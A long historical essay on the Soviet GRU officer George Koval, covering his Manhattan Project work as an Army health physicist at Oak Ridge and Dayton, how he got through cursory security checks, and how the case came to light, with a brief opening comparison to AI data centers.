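# George Koval's espionage at Oak Ridge and Dayton, and what it means for AI data centers

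## Where the bomb's materials were made, and who did the work

George Koval was an American-born officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. From 1944 to 1946 he worked as a US Army technician at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio, two production sites of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The better-known atomic spies worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* counts four of them there. Koval's case raises the question of what a spy can learn at a plant that makes a weapon's materials, and how valuable that is compared with the design. The same question now applies to AI data centers, which are also production sites because they house the computers that make AI models.

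### A chain of plants

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. Few materials sustain this reaction fast enough to explode, and the Manhattan Project pursued two of them, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so concentrating it ("enrichment") takes enormous machinery. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so it has to be made from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor. Much of the difficulty with both materials was industrial, and the spending reflected this. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion, on plants and towns in Tennessee, Washington and New Mexico and on research in university laboratories.

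The uranium for the bomb was enriched at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge*, the Army took over 59,000 acres, moved out about 1,000 families, and in a little over two years had a town of 75,000 people there, the fifth largest in the state. The Y-12 plant separated uranium-235 with electromagnets, in seventeen large installations the staff called racetracks. Copper was so scarce that the builders borrowed 14,700 tons of silver from the US Treasury for the magnets. The K-25 plant used gaseous diffusion, which separates the two kinds of uranium because, as gases, they pass through porous barriers at slightly different speeds. It began production in stages from February 1945. When both plants had problems, General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, authorized a third, S-50, which used heat.

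By 1945, the three uranium plants at Oak Ridge worked together instead of competing to make the same product. K-25 and S-50 partly enriched the uranium and passed it on to Y-12, which produced the final material for Los Alamos. Someone who knew only one of the plants well would not have understood the whole process.

The fourth Oak Ridge site, X-10, made plutonium. It was a pilot reactor with a small separation plant attached, complete by November 1943, and it gave Los Alamos plutonium for experiments and engineers practice in running a reactor. Hanford, in Washington State, then made plutonium in bulk. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, a 2007 Kremlin press release called Koval the only Soviet intelligence officer to get inside the American plants that produced plutonium, enriched uranium and polonium. Koval never served at Hanford, so the plutonium plant in that claim is presumably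 the pilot plant at X-10.

The bomb's materials all went to Los Alamos under guard. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025) describes heavily armed convoys that carried Hanford's plutonium in military ambulances to Utah, where a second convoy took it on to New Mexico. Trucks brought the uranium from Oak Ridge in much the same way, with counterintelligence agents as extra guards.

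### Polonium and the Dayton Project

The bomb also needed far smaller amounts of polonium-210, a strongly radioactive and short-lived form of polonium. The wartime initiators, the parts that released neutrons to start the chain reaction at the right moment, depended on it. The plutonium in a plutonium bomb is in a state to explode properly only for an instant. If the reaction starts too early, the bomb blows itself apart before releasing most of its energy, and if it starts too late, the plutonium can no longer explode properly.

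Chemists at Los Alamos settled on polonium in 1943, at first for a different type of bomb. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, later judged in its official history that this work was "perhaps essential to the success" of the plutonium bomb. (Groves had commissioned that history in late 1944 as a classified, many-volume record, as the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* explains. The Dayton chapter has a long appendix by the staff who did the work, and it is the best single source on the place.)

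Marie and Pierre Curie discovered polonium in 1898, as Miller notes in *Dayton, OH*, so the Department of Energy's *The Dayton Project, 1943-1945* is mistaken when it describes polonium as existing "only in theory" at the time. At the end of 1943, the Dayton staff visited a Firestone company that had a process for getting polonium for spark plugs, but nobody had a way to make it in large amounts, very pure, and on a schedule. Half of any batch of polonium-210 decays in about 138 days, and only about a sixth is left after a year. A country that wants plutonium bombs of this kind therefore needs a plant that keeps running to replace the polonium that decays.

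Groves and his advisers had already recruited Charles Allen Thomas, research director of the Monsanto Chemical Company, to coordinate the project's plutonium chemistry. In the summer of 1943, Monsanto took on the polonium work too. Thomas and his deputies estimated that about twelve chemists would be enough. They considered Oak Ridge, but found no suitable building there and disliked the idea for administrative reasons. Monsanto instead did the work in Dayton, where it had its central research department, although rental space was scarce there too.

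Planning and recruiting for the Dayton project began in a single room at Monsanto's laboratory. In October 1943, research moved into a three-story brick seminary from 1879 that the school board had been using as a warehouse. For production, Monsanto took the Runnymede Playhouse, a private recreation hall in the wealthy suburb of Oakwood that belonged to the family of Thomas's wife. It had a stage, a squash court, and a tennis court with a cork floor. Monsanto chose it because it was the only building in Dayton ready for immediate use, and security officials approved it. According to the Department of Energy, Thomas promised his mother-in-law that she would get it back in its original condition. The work left the building radioactive, and it was demolished in 1950.

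Dayton was tiny by the standards of the project. The Manhattan District counted 46 full-time employees there at the end of 1943, 101 a year later, 201 at the end of 1945 and 334 at the end of 1946, plus a few dozen soldiers. Dayton therefore probably had between 130 and 240 people when Koval arrived in June 1945. Spending there through 1946 totaled about $3.87 million by the Department of Energy's figures, less than 0.2 percent of what Groves had spent on the whole project.

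| | Oak Ridge | Dayton |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Enriched uranium; trial amounts of plutonium | Purified polonium |
| People | Town of 75,000 | 201 employees at the end of 1945, plus soldiers |
| Site | 59,000 acres, purpose-built plants | A former seminary, a playhouse and, later, a rented warehouse |
| Setting | Closed government town | City streets and a residential suburb |

Workers placed very pure bismuth, a common metal, in the X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, where neutrons turned a small part of it into polonium. The irradiated metal went to Dayton, where Monsanto's chemists extracted and purified the polonium before it was sent to Los Alamos. In the early months the chemists also worked on residues from a radium refinery at Port Hope, Canada, until the bismuth route proved better. The first shipment left for Los Alamos on March 15, 1944. By June 1945, Miller writes, Dayton was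 sending 35 curies (a unit of radioactivity) a week. At about that time Hanford's reactors took over the irradiation from X-10. Koval's two postings were therefore at successive stages of the same process, although he reached Dayton just as Oak Ridge's part in it was ending.

According to the official history, Los Alamos both developed and manufactured the initiators, using polonium from Dayton. The Atomic Heritage Foundation instead writes that Dayton was developing the initiator when Koval was there. The first written hint that Monsanto might take over manufacturing the initiators is a letter of April 19, 1946, two months after Koval left the Army. A spy at Dayton in 1945 was well placed to learn how to make polonium, but probably much less well placed to learn how the initiator worked.

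During the war, polonium was made in a playhouse with a glass roof. In 1946 the Manhattan District ordered a replacement plant near Miamisburg, Ohio. It wanted the plant built underground, able to withstand a 2,000-pound armor-piercing bomb, and protected against biological and chemical attack, partly because polonium was key to making bombs.

### Secrecy, and the people who had to cross it

Groves's organization relied on compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information the job required. The National WWII Museum writes that most people at Oak Ridge had only a small understanding of what the place was for. Dayton's first chemists signed on without knowing the real nature of the work. The official Dayton history omits how much polonium the plant produced because those figures were classified higher than the history itself. The staff filed them in a separate top-secret supplement.

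The sites also had guards and fences. By the end of 1946 Dayton's payroll listed 43 people under "protection", nearly as many as the 49 in research. According to the U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project*, its Counter Intelligence Corps began organizing an intelligence section for the project in February 1943, and by that August the section was headquartered at Oak Ridge and responsible for all security in the Manhattan District. Koval was posted to Oak Ridge a year later.

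Some jobs, including health physics, cut across the compartments. Health physicists measure radiation and protect workers from it. The bomb project had more or less created the occupation. Koval's biographer Ann Hagedorn describes the duties as finding out how much radiation workers could tolerate, working out shielding, inventing the monitoring instruments and running laboratory tests, according to a 2021 review in the CIA's journal by an analyst writing as J. E. Leonardson.

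The main health concern at Dayton was polonium inside the body. It spread easily around a laboratory, and the Manhattan District considered it virtually impossible to work with polonium without taking some in, though the body also eliminated it quickly. Monsanto began health measures on November 11, 1943, the day after the first three tons of radioactive lead residue arrived. The safety limits had no experimental basis and were estimated by analogy with other substances. Captain Bernard Wolf, an Army radiologist, took charge of the health program in April 1945 and tightened it, and Koval joined the site two months later. Urine testing was the main check on exposure, and Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that the project screened thousands of samples for polonium.

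A health physicist can't work from one room, because the job requires knowing where the radioactive material is, roughly how much there is, which steps of the process let it escape, and who handles it. Compartmentalization works by keeping those facts apart, but the workers' safety depended on somebody knowing all of them. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* reports that at Oak Ridge, Koval was assigned to monitor radiation levels throughout the complex.

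### Soldiers at the bench

Koval did this work in uniform because of a labor shortage. The project needed every kind of worker, from laborers to Nobel Prize winners in the words of the Manhattan District's personnel history, and competed for them with the rest of the war economy. The shortage was worst among scientists. By 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*, junior scientists were about the only ones still available. Many of them were liable to the draft, so the project could train a young chemist and then lose him to the infantry.

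The Army responded by drafting such people and keeping them in the project. On May 22, 1943, it approved the Special Engineer Detachment (SED), a unit that assigned technically trained soldiers to the project's sites. Some members were civilians already working at those sites when the Army inducted them. According to the National Academies, the others came from the Army's specialized training program, a national roster of scientists, graduate students recommended by universities, and enlisted men whom recruiters interviewed at camps around the country. *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project* (Spivey, 2025) reports that about 29 percent of SED members had college degrees, so a soldier with a degree stood out somewhat.

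The SED was initially authorized to have 334 men, and its authorized maximum peaked at 6,032 in December 1945. The Department of Energy puts its actual strength at over 3,000 by 1945. The site figures roughly agree. The Y-12 National Security Complex gives over 1,800 at Los Alamos and more than 1,200 at Oak Ridge in September 1945, while the National Academies give a slightly lower peak of 1,176 for Oak Ridge. Koval was thus one of more than a thousand technical soldiers at Oak Ridge, and later one of 30 to 40 at Dayton.

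The Army used soldiers partly for security, since some tasks seemed too sensitive for a contractor's employees. Yet at least two Soviet spies, Koval and Oscar Seborer, came in as soldiers. Seborer, the most recently identified of the four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, went through the same Army training program as Koval and joined the SED in 1944. He also started at Oak Ridge, but the Army had moved him to Los Alamos by December 1944.

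### The GRU

The Soviet Union had two foreign intelligence services at work in the United States during the war, and writers on atomic espionage often confuse them. The GRU was part of the armed forces. The NKVD was the commissariat of internal affairs, which also ran the secret police, and its intelligence work later passed to the KGB. Each service had its own officers, networks and files, so material on one is a poor guide to the other. Koval belonged to the GRU. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg belonged to the NKVD, though Smithsonian Magazine uses the later name and calls them "KGB-run".

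Hagedorn called her biography *Sleeper Agent*, but Leonardson, in the CIA review, objects to the title because Koval was a serving intelligence officer, not a man waiting for activation. A more exact term is "penetration agent", which means a trained agent placed inside a target organization, as opposed to an employee who offers to spy or is persuaded to. Koval was trained, and the GRU sent him to the United States, but "placed" fits less clearly because the US Army assigned him to Oak Ridge.

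## How Koval reached Oak Ridge and Dayton

Before the US Army posted George Koval to Oak Ridge in 1944, he had spent eight years in the Soviet Union, become a Soviet citizen, earned a degree in Moscow and joined the GRU. The Army apparently knew none of this. Koval served under his real name but had hidden his past by giving a few false answers on an Army form.

### From Sioux City to Moscow

Koval grew up in Sioux City, Iowa, where his parents had settled after leaving the Russian Empire. His father Abram was a carpenter from a small town near Minsk, and his mother Ethel was a rabbi's daughter. Both were committed socialists, according to an interview with Hagedorn in Weiss's *The Soviet spy who stole atomic secrets in Dayton*. By 1925 Abram headed the local chapter of an association that promoted Jewish settlement in the Soviet Union.

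Koval finished high school in 1929 at fifteen, the leading member of the debate squad, and then studied engineering at the University of Iowa for two and a half years. Smithsonian Magazine reports that neighbors interviewed by the FBI in the 1950s remembered him talking openly about his communist beliefs. The Times of Israel's *How a Jewish Manhattan Project scientist quietly helped the Soviets* reports that he attended a Communist Youth League conference in 1930 and was arrested a year later. According to Weiss, he was accused of inciting a raid on the office of the county's overseer of the poor. All this happened in the American Midwest, where an Army investigator could have asked about it.

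The family left for the Soviet Union during the Depression. Weiss dates the departure to 1931, but Leonardson, in the CIA review, says they arrived in July 1932, and most other accounts give 1932. The later date is more likely. Koval graduated from high school in June 1929 and then spent two and a half years at university, which would have lasted until about the start of 1932, and the family's US passport photograph also dates from that year.

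The Kovals had hoped to return to the Minsk area, but the Soviet authorities would not let them. They settled in Birobidzhan, the center of a region near the Manchurian border that Stalin had set aside for Jews. In 1936 Paul Novick, who edited a communist Yiddish daily in New York, visited the town and told his readers that the Kovals, once small storekeepers in Sioux City, now lived free of worry. Anyone looking for the family in the late 1930s could therefore have learned from an American newspaper where they lived.

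George worked on a collective farm, improved his Russian and became the farm's main mechanic, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In 1934 the Mendeleev Institute of Chemical Technology in Moscow accepted him. He married a fellow student, Lyudmila Ivanova, and graduated with honors in 1939.

How and when the GRU recruited him is unclear. Hagedorn doesn't know whether he had a choice, but she thinks he acted largely to protect his family. His wife Lyudmila's background was a liability during Stalin's purges. Her father had owned a small chocolate factory, according to Smithsonian Magazine, while Weiss describes her as a member of the imperial aristocracy. Hagedorn found that someone living in the couple's Moscow apartment had reported them to the government in late 1938 or early 1939. She argues that an intelligence officer's relatives could expect protection even if he died abroad.

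Koval wrote about this period decades later, in letters to Arnold Kramish, an American scientist who had served with him in the U.S. Army and found him again in 2000. He said the Soviet army drafted him in 1939 to cover up his disappearance from Moscow. He turned down an offer of military training and service as an officer, and he never took the oath or wore a Soviet uniform. This account is hard to reconcile with Hagedorn's description of him as an officer of Soviet military intelligence from 1939. The term fits his work better than his rank, since his papers listed him as an untrained rifleman with the rank of private when he left the Soviet military in 1949.

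### New York under his own name

In a letter to Kramish some sixty years later, Koval said that he entered the United States at San Francisco in October 1940. He had crossed on a small tanker, and he "just walked out through the control point" with the captain and the captain's wife and little daughter. Leonardson puts the arrival in September. Koval's letter is the only first-hand account, but he wrote it so long afterward that neither month is certain. His parents had already given up their American passport. If his account is right, the border officials presumably made no record that he was coming from the Soviet Union.

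Koval's assignment was to collect American research on chemical and biological weapons. By January 1941 he was in New York, where Kramish says he became deputy head of the GRU's station. The station used the Raven Electric Company as a cover, which had two offices in Manhattan and supplied General Electric and other firms. His handler was Benjamin Lassen, who ran agents from his own business office. Koval lived in the Bronx, in a housing complex founded to preserve Yiddish culture, and falsely told colleagues that he was a native New Yorker, an only child, an orphan and a bachelor.

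On January 2, 1941, he registered for the draft, giving his real name and a Bronx address. None of the accounts mentions a lie at this stage. Using his real name had advantages for a spy, since Koval had been born and raised in America. But it also connected him to the records his family had left in Iowa and to the passport they had used to travel to the Soviet Union.

That fall he enrolled in chemistry classes in Columbia University's extension program. Hagedorn believes he went there to meet scientists, when Columbia had some of the world's leading physicists. The classes also gave him an American explanation for knowing some of the chemistry he had learned in Moscow. The Army later took an interest in the classes.

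The GRU seems not to have wanted Koval in the Army. Raven obtained a one-year job-related deferment for him, starting in February 1942. According to Vladimir Lota, a Russian historian who has written on the GRU and the atomic bomb, Koval's handlers feared that military service would interfere with his work on chemical weapons. Hagedorn thinks Koval may have expected Moscow to recall him before he had to serve. Moscow did not, and the Army inducted him on February 4, 1943, after the deferment ran out.

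### What he told the Army

Koval's best-documented deceptions are in his induction paperwork. He claimed that his parents were dead, though they were alive in Birobidzhan. He invented jobs in Iowa and New York to fill the years he had spent in the Soviet Union. He reported his Columbia classes but left out his Mendeleev degree and his ties to the GRU. Leonardson, who takes these details from Hagedorn's biography, calls the account a mixture of lies and truth.

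The Army had no practical way to ask a Moscow institute about its graduates in 1943, so omitting his degree was fairly safe for Koval. Inventing jobs was much riskier. A letter to a supposed employer might have shown that he had never worked there, and a few questions in Sioux City might have found someone who knew that the family had left for the Soviet Union. His Army file also showed a work history in Iowa, although he claimed in New York to be a local. Presumably the people who heard that claim did not read the file.

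After Koval finished basic training at Fort Dix, New Jersey, the Army sent him to the Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, where a unit sorted soldiers for further training. Weiss reports that Koval scored 152 on the Army's classification test, a result Weiss calls stratospheric. On August 11, 1943, Koval entered the Army Specialized Training Program, which sent able enlisted men to college, and began studying electrical engineering at City College in New York. The Army was looking for aptitude and technical schooling, so his test score and his chemistry course at Columbia counted in his favor.

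Most of his classmates were about ten years younger and looked up to him. One of them, Kramish, later described oddities they had noticed but drawn no conclusion from. Koval never seemed to do homework, which made sense once Kramish learned that he already had a degree. He smoked his cigarettes until they nearly burned his fingers, pinching the end in a way that Kramish recognized only after the war, when he saw people do it in Europe. Another classmate, Stewart Bloom, noticed that Koval, supposedly a New Yorker, didn't have a New York accent. Bloom assumed, correctly, that he came straight from Iowa, and thought little more about it during the war.

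It's difficult to blame his classmates for missing the clues. Clever older students who skip their homework are not unusual, and Koval also taught the others to evade bed check by arranging pillows under their blankets. His accent was the most useful clue, but only to someone who could see his Army file.

### Into the bomb project

The Army dissolved the college program in early 1944 because it needed combat troops, and most of the students went to the infantry. Koval, Kramish and about a dozen others from City College went to the SED instead. The Atomic Heritage Foundation says Koval spent eight months at City College and dates his selection to August 1944. Eight months from August 1943 would end in spring 1944, which leaves several months before his selection unexplained. Weiss writes that the course lasted a year, which would close the gap but is hard to reconcile with the program ending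 in early 1944.

Hagedorn could not establish exactly how Koval was assigned to Oak Ridge, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *How a Jewish spy infiltrated the U.S. atomic program*. She thinks the Army most likely just matched a capable man to a job. The nuclear historian Robert S. Norris calls the posting a lucky hit for the GRU.

Koval arrived at Oak Ridge in August 1944 and became a health physicist. He was an enlisted man, a corporal according to the St. Louis Jewish Light, though several accounts call him a "health physics officer". FBI files cited by Smithsonian Magazine show that the job gave him top-secret clearance. Leonardson writes that nobody did more than "the most cursory background check". Of all the checks in his career, this is the one where one would most expect a review of his past.

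The table lists the five points at which officials could have stopped Koval. The last column is inferred from records and witnesses that existed at the time.

| Gate | What officials wanted to know | What Koval gave them | What could have exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft registration, January 1941 | At least his name and address | His real name and a Bronx address; no known lie | The family passport of 1932 |
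| Induction, February 1943 | Family, jobs and schooling | Dead parents, invented jobs, Columbia classes; no mention of Moscow | The supposed employers; the 1936 newspaper article about his family |
| Army college program, August 1943 | Aptitude and schooling | A test score of 152 and the Columbia classes; still no Moscow degree | People at the University of Iowa who knew him as a communist |
| SED, mid-1944 | Technical training; the exact selection is unexplained | No new answers on record | The Sioux City arrest |
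| Top-secret clearance, 1944 | His background, in a cursory check | No new answers on record | Former neighbors in Sioux City |

On June 27, 1945, the Army transferred Koval to Dayton, again as a health physicist. The Atomic Heritage Foundation, Smithsonian Magazine and Leonardson all give June 1945, but some accounts get the date wrong. Owen Pagano's undergraduate thesis on the case, *The Spy Who Stole the Urchin*, puts the move in 1944, and Weiss gives June in one place and July in another. The 1944 date would put Koval at Dayton for much of the period when the plant was learning to supply the first plutonium bombs. He actually arrived nineteen days before the first test of such a bomb, on July 16, 1945, and most of his time there came after the war had ended.

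Soldiers at the Dayton sites wore civilian clothes, and Koval settled in easily. He shared lodgings with a roommate who had also come from Oak Ridge, joined a bowling league and dated Janet Fisher, a 22-year-old who worked that summer at the playhouse where Monsanto purified the polonium. On Sunday evenings he played bridge with her family. Fisher's mother found it suspicious that he would never talk about his own family, but nothing suggests that she reported it. We know of her suspicion only from FBI documents written years later, but she seems to have felt it at the time, unlike the classmates who reinterpreted his habits afterwards.

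### Why the checks passed him

Employees of the bomb project went through a routine clearance, and counterintelligence agents then investigated some of them more thoroughly. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history, they usually did so because the preliminary information suggested a risk or because the routine procedure had produced too little information. Typical cases were scientists and technicians who had recently come from abroad, especially from Axis-controlled areas.

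Koval was a technician who had recently come from abroad, but the Army did not know this because he had made up jobs in Iowa and New York to cover his years away. The central weakness seems to be that whether a man got a thorough check depended mostly on his initial information, much of which he supplied himself, so a careful liar could avoid the check that would have caught him. By this description, access to all of Oak Ridge was not in itself a usual reason for a deeper investigation.

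The investigators had plenty of other work. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes the project's official count of more than 1,000 general subversion investigations, over 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. These figures count investigations, not clearances, but they show how rare close scrutiny was. Oak Ridge alone had 75,000 people, so even if all the subversion cases had been there, that would be about one for every 75 residents.

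For this work, the head of the project's security division drew 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the Army's counterintelligence pool, and the project also recruited many civilians. It had eleven branch offices across the country. The counterintelligence detachment was new. *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)*, an item from DVIDS, the US military's media service, dates its activation to eight months before Koval reached Oak Ridge.

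Most of the leak cases seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South gave sermons that mentioned the destructive energy in uranium-235. Investigators learned of the sermons because people had heard them, and traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Their organization never sent anyone to Sioux City to ask about George Koval, because he gave nobody a reason to open a case.

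Some of the agents were evidently good at their jobs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Atom Bomb Espionage* repeats the official history's praise for undercover men who posed as electricians, gamblers and exterminators, including one who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. But their job was to evaluate suspects, so they were no help against Koval, whom nobody suspected.

Writers have offered several broader explanations for the failure. One is that American counterintelligence was focused on Germany, while the Soviet Union was an ally. The Federalist's *The Spy Who Got Away With Stealing America's Nuclear Secrets* (2021) lists this among the reasons given in Hagedorn's book, and the official history partly supports it. The Army designed the security system chiefly to keep information from the Axis powers, and it ran extra checks on people from Axis territory.

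But the project did not ignore Soviet spying. In 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence chief on the West Coast, investigated suspected Soviet espionage at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California. His inquiry cast suspicion on J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, whose family and friends included communists and former communists. Investigators had reason to look at people with such visible ties. Hagedorn argues that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, wrongly assumed that every Soviet spy would belong to the American Communist Party. As an adult in New York, Koval avoided other Soviet spies apart from his handler, and his communist past was in Iowa, more than a decade earlier. An investigator looking for Soviet agents through their current friends would probably have missed him even if Germany had not been a distraction.

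Kramish and others blame General Groves, who did not trust the FBI to check his scientists and preferred Army counterintelligence. This seems a weak explanation for Koval, who was a soldier. The agreement that divided such work among the agencies made the War Department's intelligence division responsible for the military establishment, so his case would most likely have fallen to the Army whatever Groves thought of the FBI. The accounts of Koval's life also mention no FBI file on him from before the 1950s. The Bureau might have found the Iowa arrest, but only if someone had asked it to search.

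A reorganization inside the Army may have done more harm. Starting in January 1944, the War Department gave its regional commands responsibility for domestic counterintelligence, along with the files on individuals that the project's security officials considered essential. Groves responded by moving the Army's atomic counterintelligence group into his own organization. It is unknown whether any of those files would have helped with Koval.

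The shortage of trained people is a better explanation, though it is easy to misapply. Groves later recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount" in security decisions, including clearances, and project leaders deliberately weighed the risk in a doubtful employee against what he could contribute. In the best-known case, Groves knew about Oppenheimer's associations, judged him "absolutely essential" and ordered his clearance in July 1943. Nobody made such a judgment about Koval, because nobody knew of any risk to weigh. If the Army had known that he was a Soviet citizen with a false employment history, it very probably would not have kept him for the sake of one more health physicist.

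The shortage must have made it tempting to give soldiers' files only a quick look, since Oak Ridge had more than a thousand technical soldiers and the Army was eager to put them to work. Oscar Seborer, the Los Alamos spy, also came in through the SED, so the weakness did not depend on Koval's talent for lying.

Duane Weise, who trained with Koval, thought there were too many coincidences and suggested instead that Koval was perhaps a double agent. Weise called this only a hypothesis, and a hurried clearance system explains the coincidences without it.

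### The job he turned down

The Army discharged Koval in February 1946, and Monsanto offered him a job at Dayton. The job would have been valuable to a Soviet spy because it offered continued access to the polonium work as a civilian. Koval turned it down, although Hagedorn thinks that Koval's handler and others wanted him to accept.

According to Leonardson, Koval expected a stricter background check. The war was over, so there was less pressure to fill jobs quickly, and security was tightening. The Army had sent him to Dayton as a soldier, but Monsanto's check on a new employee would have had to start with his past and would probably have found the lies he had told at induction. Hagedorn told The Times of Israel that Koval knew investigators might discover the 1930 youth conference and the arrest.

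Koval also faced a new danger after Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk in Canada, defected in September 1945 and the hunt for atomic spies began. Koval worked for the GRU too, and he could not be sure how much the Americans would learn about it.

The Times of Israel reports that the US Army made the job offer, while Leonardson and Weiss both name Monsanto. Monsanto ran Dayton for the Army, so the two versions may describe the same job. The Times of Israel is also a little unreliable on institutions, because it calls the GRU a predecessor of the KGB and puts it under Lavrentiy Beria, who actually ran the secret police.

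Koval stayed in the United States for more than two and a half years after the refusal. He went back to the Bronx and to City College, joined an electrical engineering fraternity and took his bachelor's degree with honors on February 1, 1948. Smithsonian Magazine calls his exit unhurried. Hagedorn says that within a year anticommunist feeling was making him nervous, that he began asking Moscow to bring him home, and that he left as soon as he could. The two accounts are compatible if the GRU was slow to answer. His long stay is also consistent with a refusal driven by fear of exposure, because a returning soldier finishing college attracted much less scrutiny than an applicant to a secret plant.

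In 1948 Koval told friends he was thinking of going to Poland or Israel. Norris found that Koval obtained a US passport for six months of travel in Europe on behalf of a company called Atlas Trading. This was arguably one more missed chance to catch him, since the family had left for the Soviet Union on an American passport in 1932 and the State Department presumably still had a file on it. In October he sailed for Le Havre, France, on the liner *America*, and by November he was in Moscow.

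Koval wrote a long report for the GRU, but the service did not keep him, and he left the military in July 1949. He earned a doctorate at the Mendeleev Institute in 1952 and then could not find work. He was Jewish at a time of official antisemitism, American by birth, and unable to explain what he had done during the war. He later wrote to Kramish that employers may have worried he was an American spy. After Stalin's death in 1953, the GRU intervened on his behalf. Weiss writes that Koval used his past to get a professorship, but Koval recalled getting only a laboratory assistant's job at Mendeleev, even with an order from the minister of education. He worked his way up to teaching there, and students sometimes giggled at his American pronunciation of Russian technical terms. He retired in the late 1980s and died in Moscow on January 31, 2006, at 92.

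### The FBI inquiry

The FBI began looking for Koval in 1954, six years after he sailed and five years after the first Soviet atomic test. Leonardson writes that the search grew out of the investigation of another suspect. An earlier Smithsonian Magazine article described the reason for the search as unclear. Leonardson's account is probably better because it is based on the book by Hagedorn, who got thousands of pages of FBI files declassified after the Smithsonian article appeared.

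Agents questioned his friends, relatives and colleagues. They visited Bloom at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, where he worked by then. The file ran to more than a thousand pages in six volumes. In June 1956 Hoover wrote to the State Department's security director about the case. According to Leonardson, the FBI uncovered the truth about Koval's past and his role, but Smithsonian Magazine reports that the raw files contain no conclusion about his activities or motives. They contain a few traces of him after 1948, including a postcard from Argentina and a reported sighting in Paris. Neither yielded anything further, and the investigation petered out.

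The FBI's inquiry is the best evidence that the Army could have caught Koval. Much of what is known about his youth comes from people in Iowa who answered the FBI's questions, and most of them would presumably have answered the same questions in 1944. Weiss concludes that anyone with suspicions could have discovered Koval's secret without much difficulty. That is fair, but the FBI was by then investigating a named suspect who had disappeared, and it could spend years on him, which the Army could not have done for every technical soldier. A much smaller effort, such as confirming one employer and interviewing one neighbor for each man with access to a whole site, might well have been enough.

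HistoryNet's *American Who Infiltrated the Manhattan Project for the Soviets Honored in Russia* reports that several of Koval's Oak Ridge colleagues recalled being sworn to secrecy by the FBI. Kramish worked out from his own interview that his old friend Koval had been a spy, and spent decades trying to find him.

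## How the case became public and how its importance is judged

The FBI kept its 1950s investigation of George Koval secret, and the public first heard of him from Russia about fifty years later. This still affects how historians judge him, because nearly everything published about the contents of his reports comes from Russian military intelligence.

### Fifty years of silence

Confessions exposed several of the famous atomic spies. John Earl Haynes, an American historian of Soviet espionage, describes the sequence in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, confessed to British interrogators, and his description of his courier led the FBI to Harry Gold. Gold's confession led to David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, and Greenglass named his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg.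 The trials then made much of the evidence public. Koval had been in Moscow for more than a year when Gold confessed in 1950, so he never stood trial.

The government also had reasons to keep quiet. William Broad reported in The New York Times in November 2007 that American officials had feared the damage if Koval's activities came out. Announcing the case would have meant admitting that the Army had given a Soviet intelligence officer a top-secret clearance. According to Air Mail's *Sleeper Agent*, the FBI tried to keep the case secret for more than half a century.

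The secrecy was not perfect. Around 2000 Kramish came across references to Koval and the Mendeleev Institute at the National Archives. The institute gave him a telephone number, and Koval, his old Army friend, answered. Some people in Dayton may have known something too. Ann Hagedorn told The Times of Israel (*He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance*) that she took up the case in 2016, after a 92-year-old man who had grown up in Dayton mentioned a Soviet spy there during the war. He didn't know the spy's name. The case had been public for nine years by then, so he may have half-remembered a news story.

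Koval himself nearly made the case public. In 1999, widowed and short of money, he walked into the US embassy in Moscow and asked about veterans' benefits, for which he was not eligible, according to J. E. Leonardson's review in the CIA journal. The Russian journalist Andrei Soldatov, writing in The Daily Beast in 2016, describes an application to the Social Security Administration, which rejected it in 2000 with a one-sentence letter. The two accounts may describe stages of the same request. Leonardson mentions no American attempt to question Koval, although the FBI had spent years looking for him.

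According to Leonardson, the GRU probably feared the publicity if one of its wartime officers went begging to the Americans, so it took out his file, raised his pension, gave him awards and wrote an official history of his case. Koval explained his belated recognition differently, writing to Kramish in 2003 that he had received only a minor medal after his return, and that a rarer one came only when the historian Vladimir Lota "began digging in the archives and brought my story to light". He received the rarer medal at a closed ceremony. Both explanations could be true, since the GRU may have opened its archives to Lota because of the embassy visit. If so, the basic account of Koval's achievements began partly as an effort to avoid embarrassment.

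### From Delmar to Koval

Lota published *The GRU and the Atom Bomb* in Russian in 2002. He referred to Koval only by the code name Delmar but wrote that Delmar was born in the United States, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. Kramish was corresponding with Koval at the time and was one of the few Westerners who could have identified Delmar.

By most accounts, President Vladimir Putin visited a new GRU museum in Moscow in 2006, the year Koval died, saw Koval's portrait and asked who he was. Publishers Weekly's summary of Hagedorn's book, *Sleeper Agent*, treats it as fact that Putin hadn't known of Koval, while Smithsonian Magazine says only that he may have learned of him that way. The story is plausible because Putin had served in the KGB, which ran its own spies separately from the GRU.

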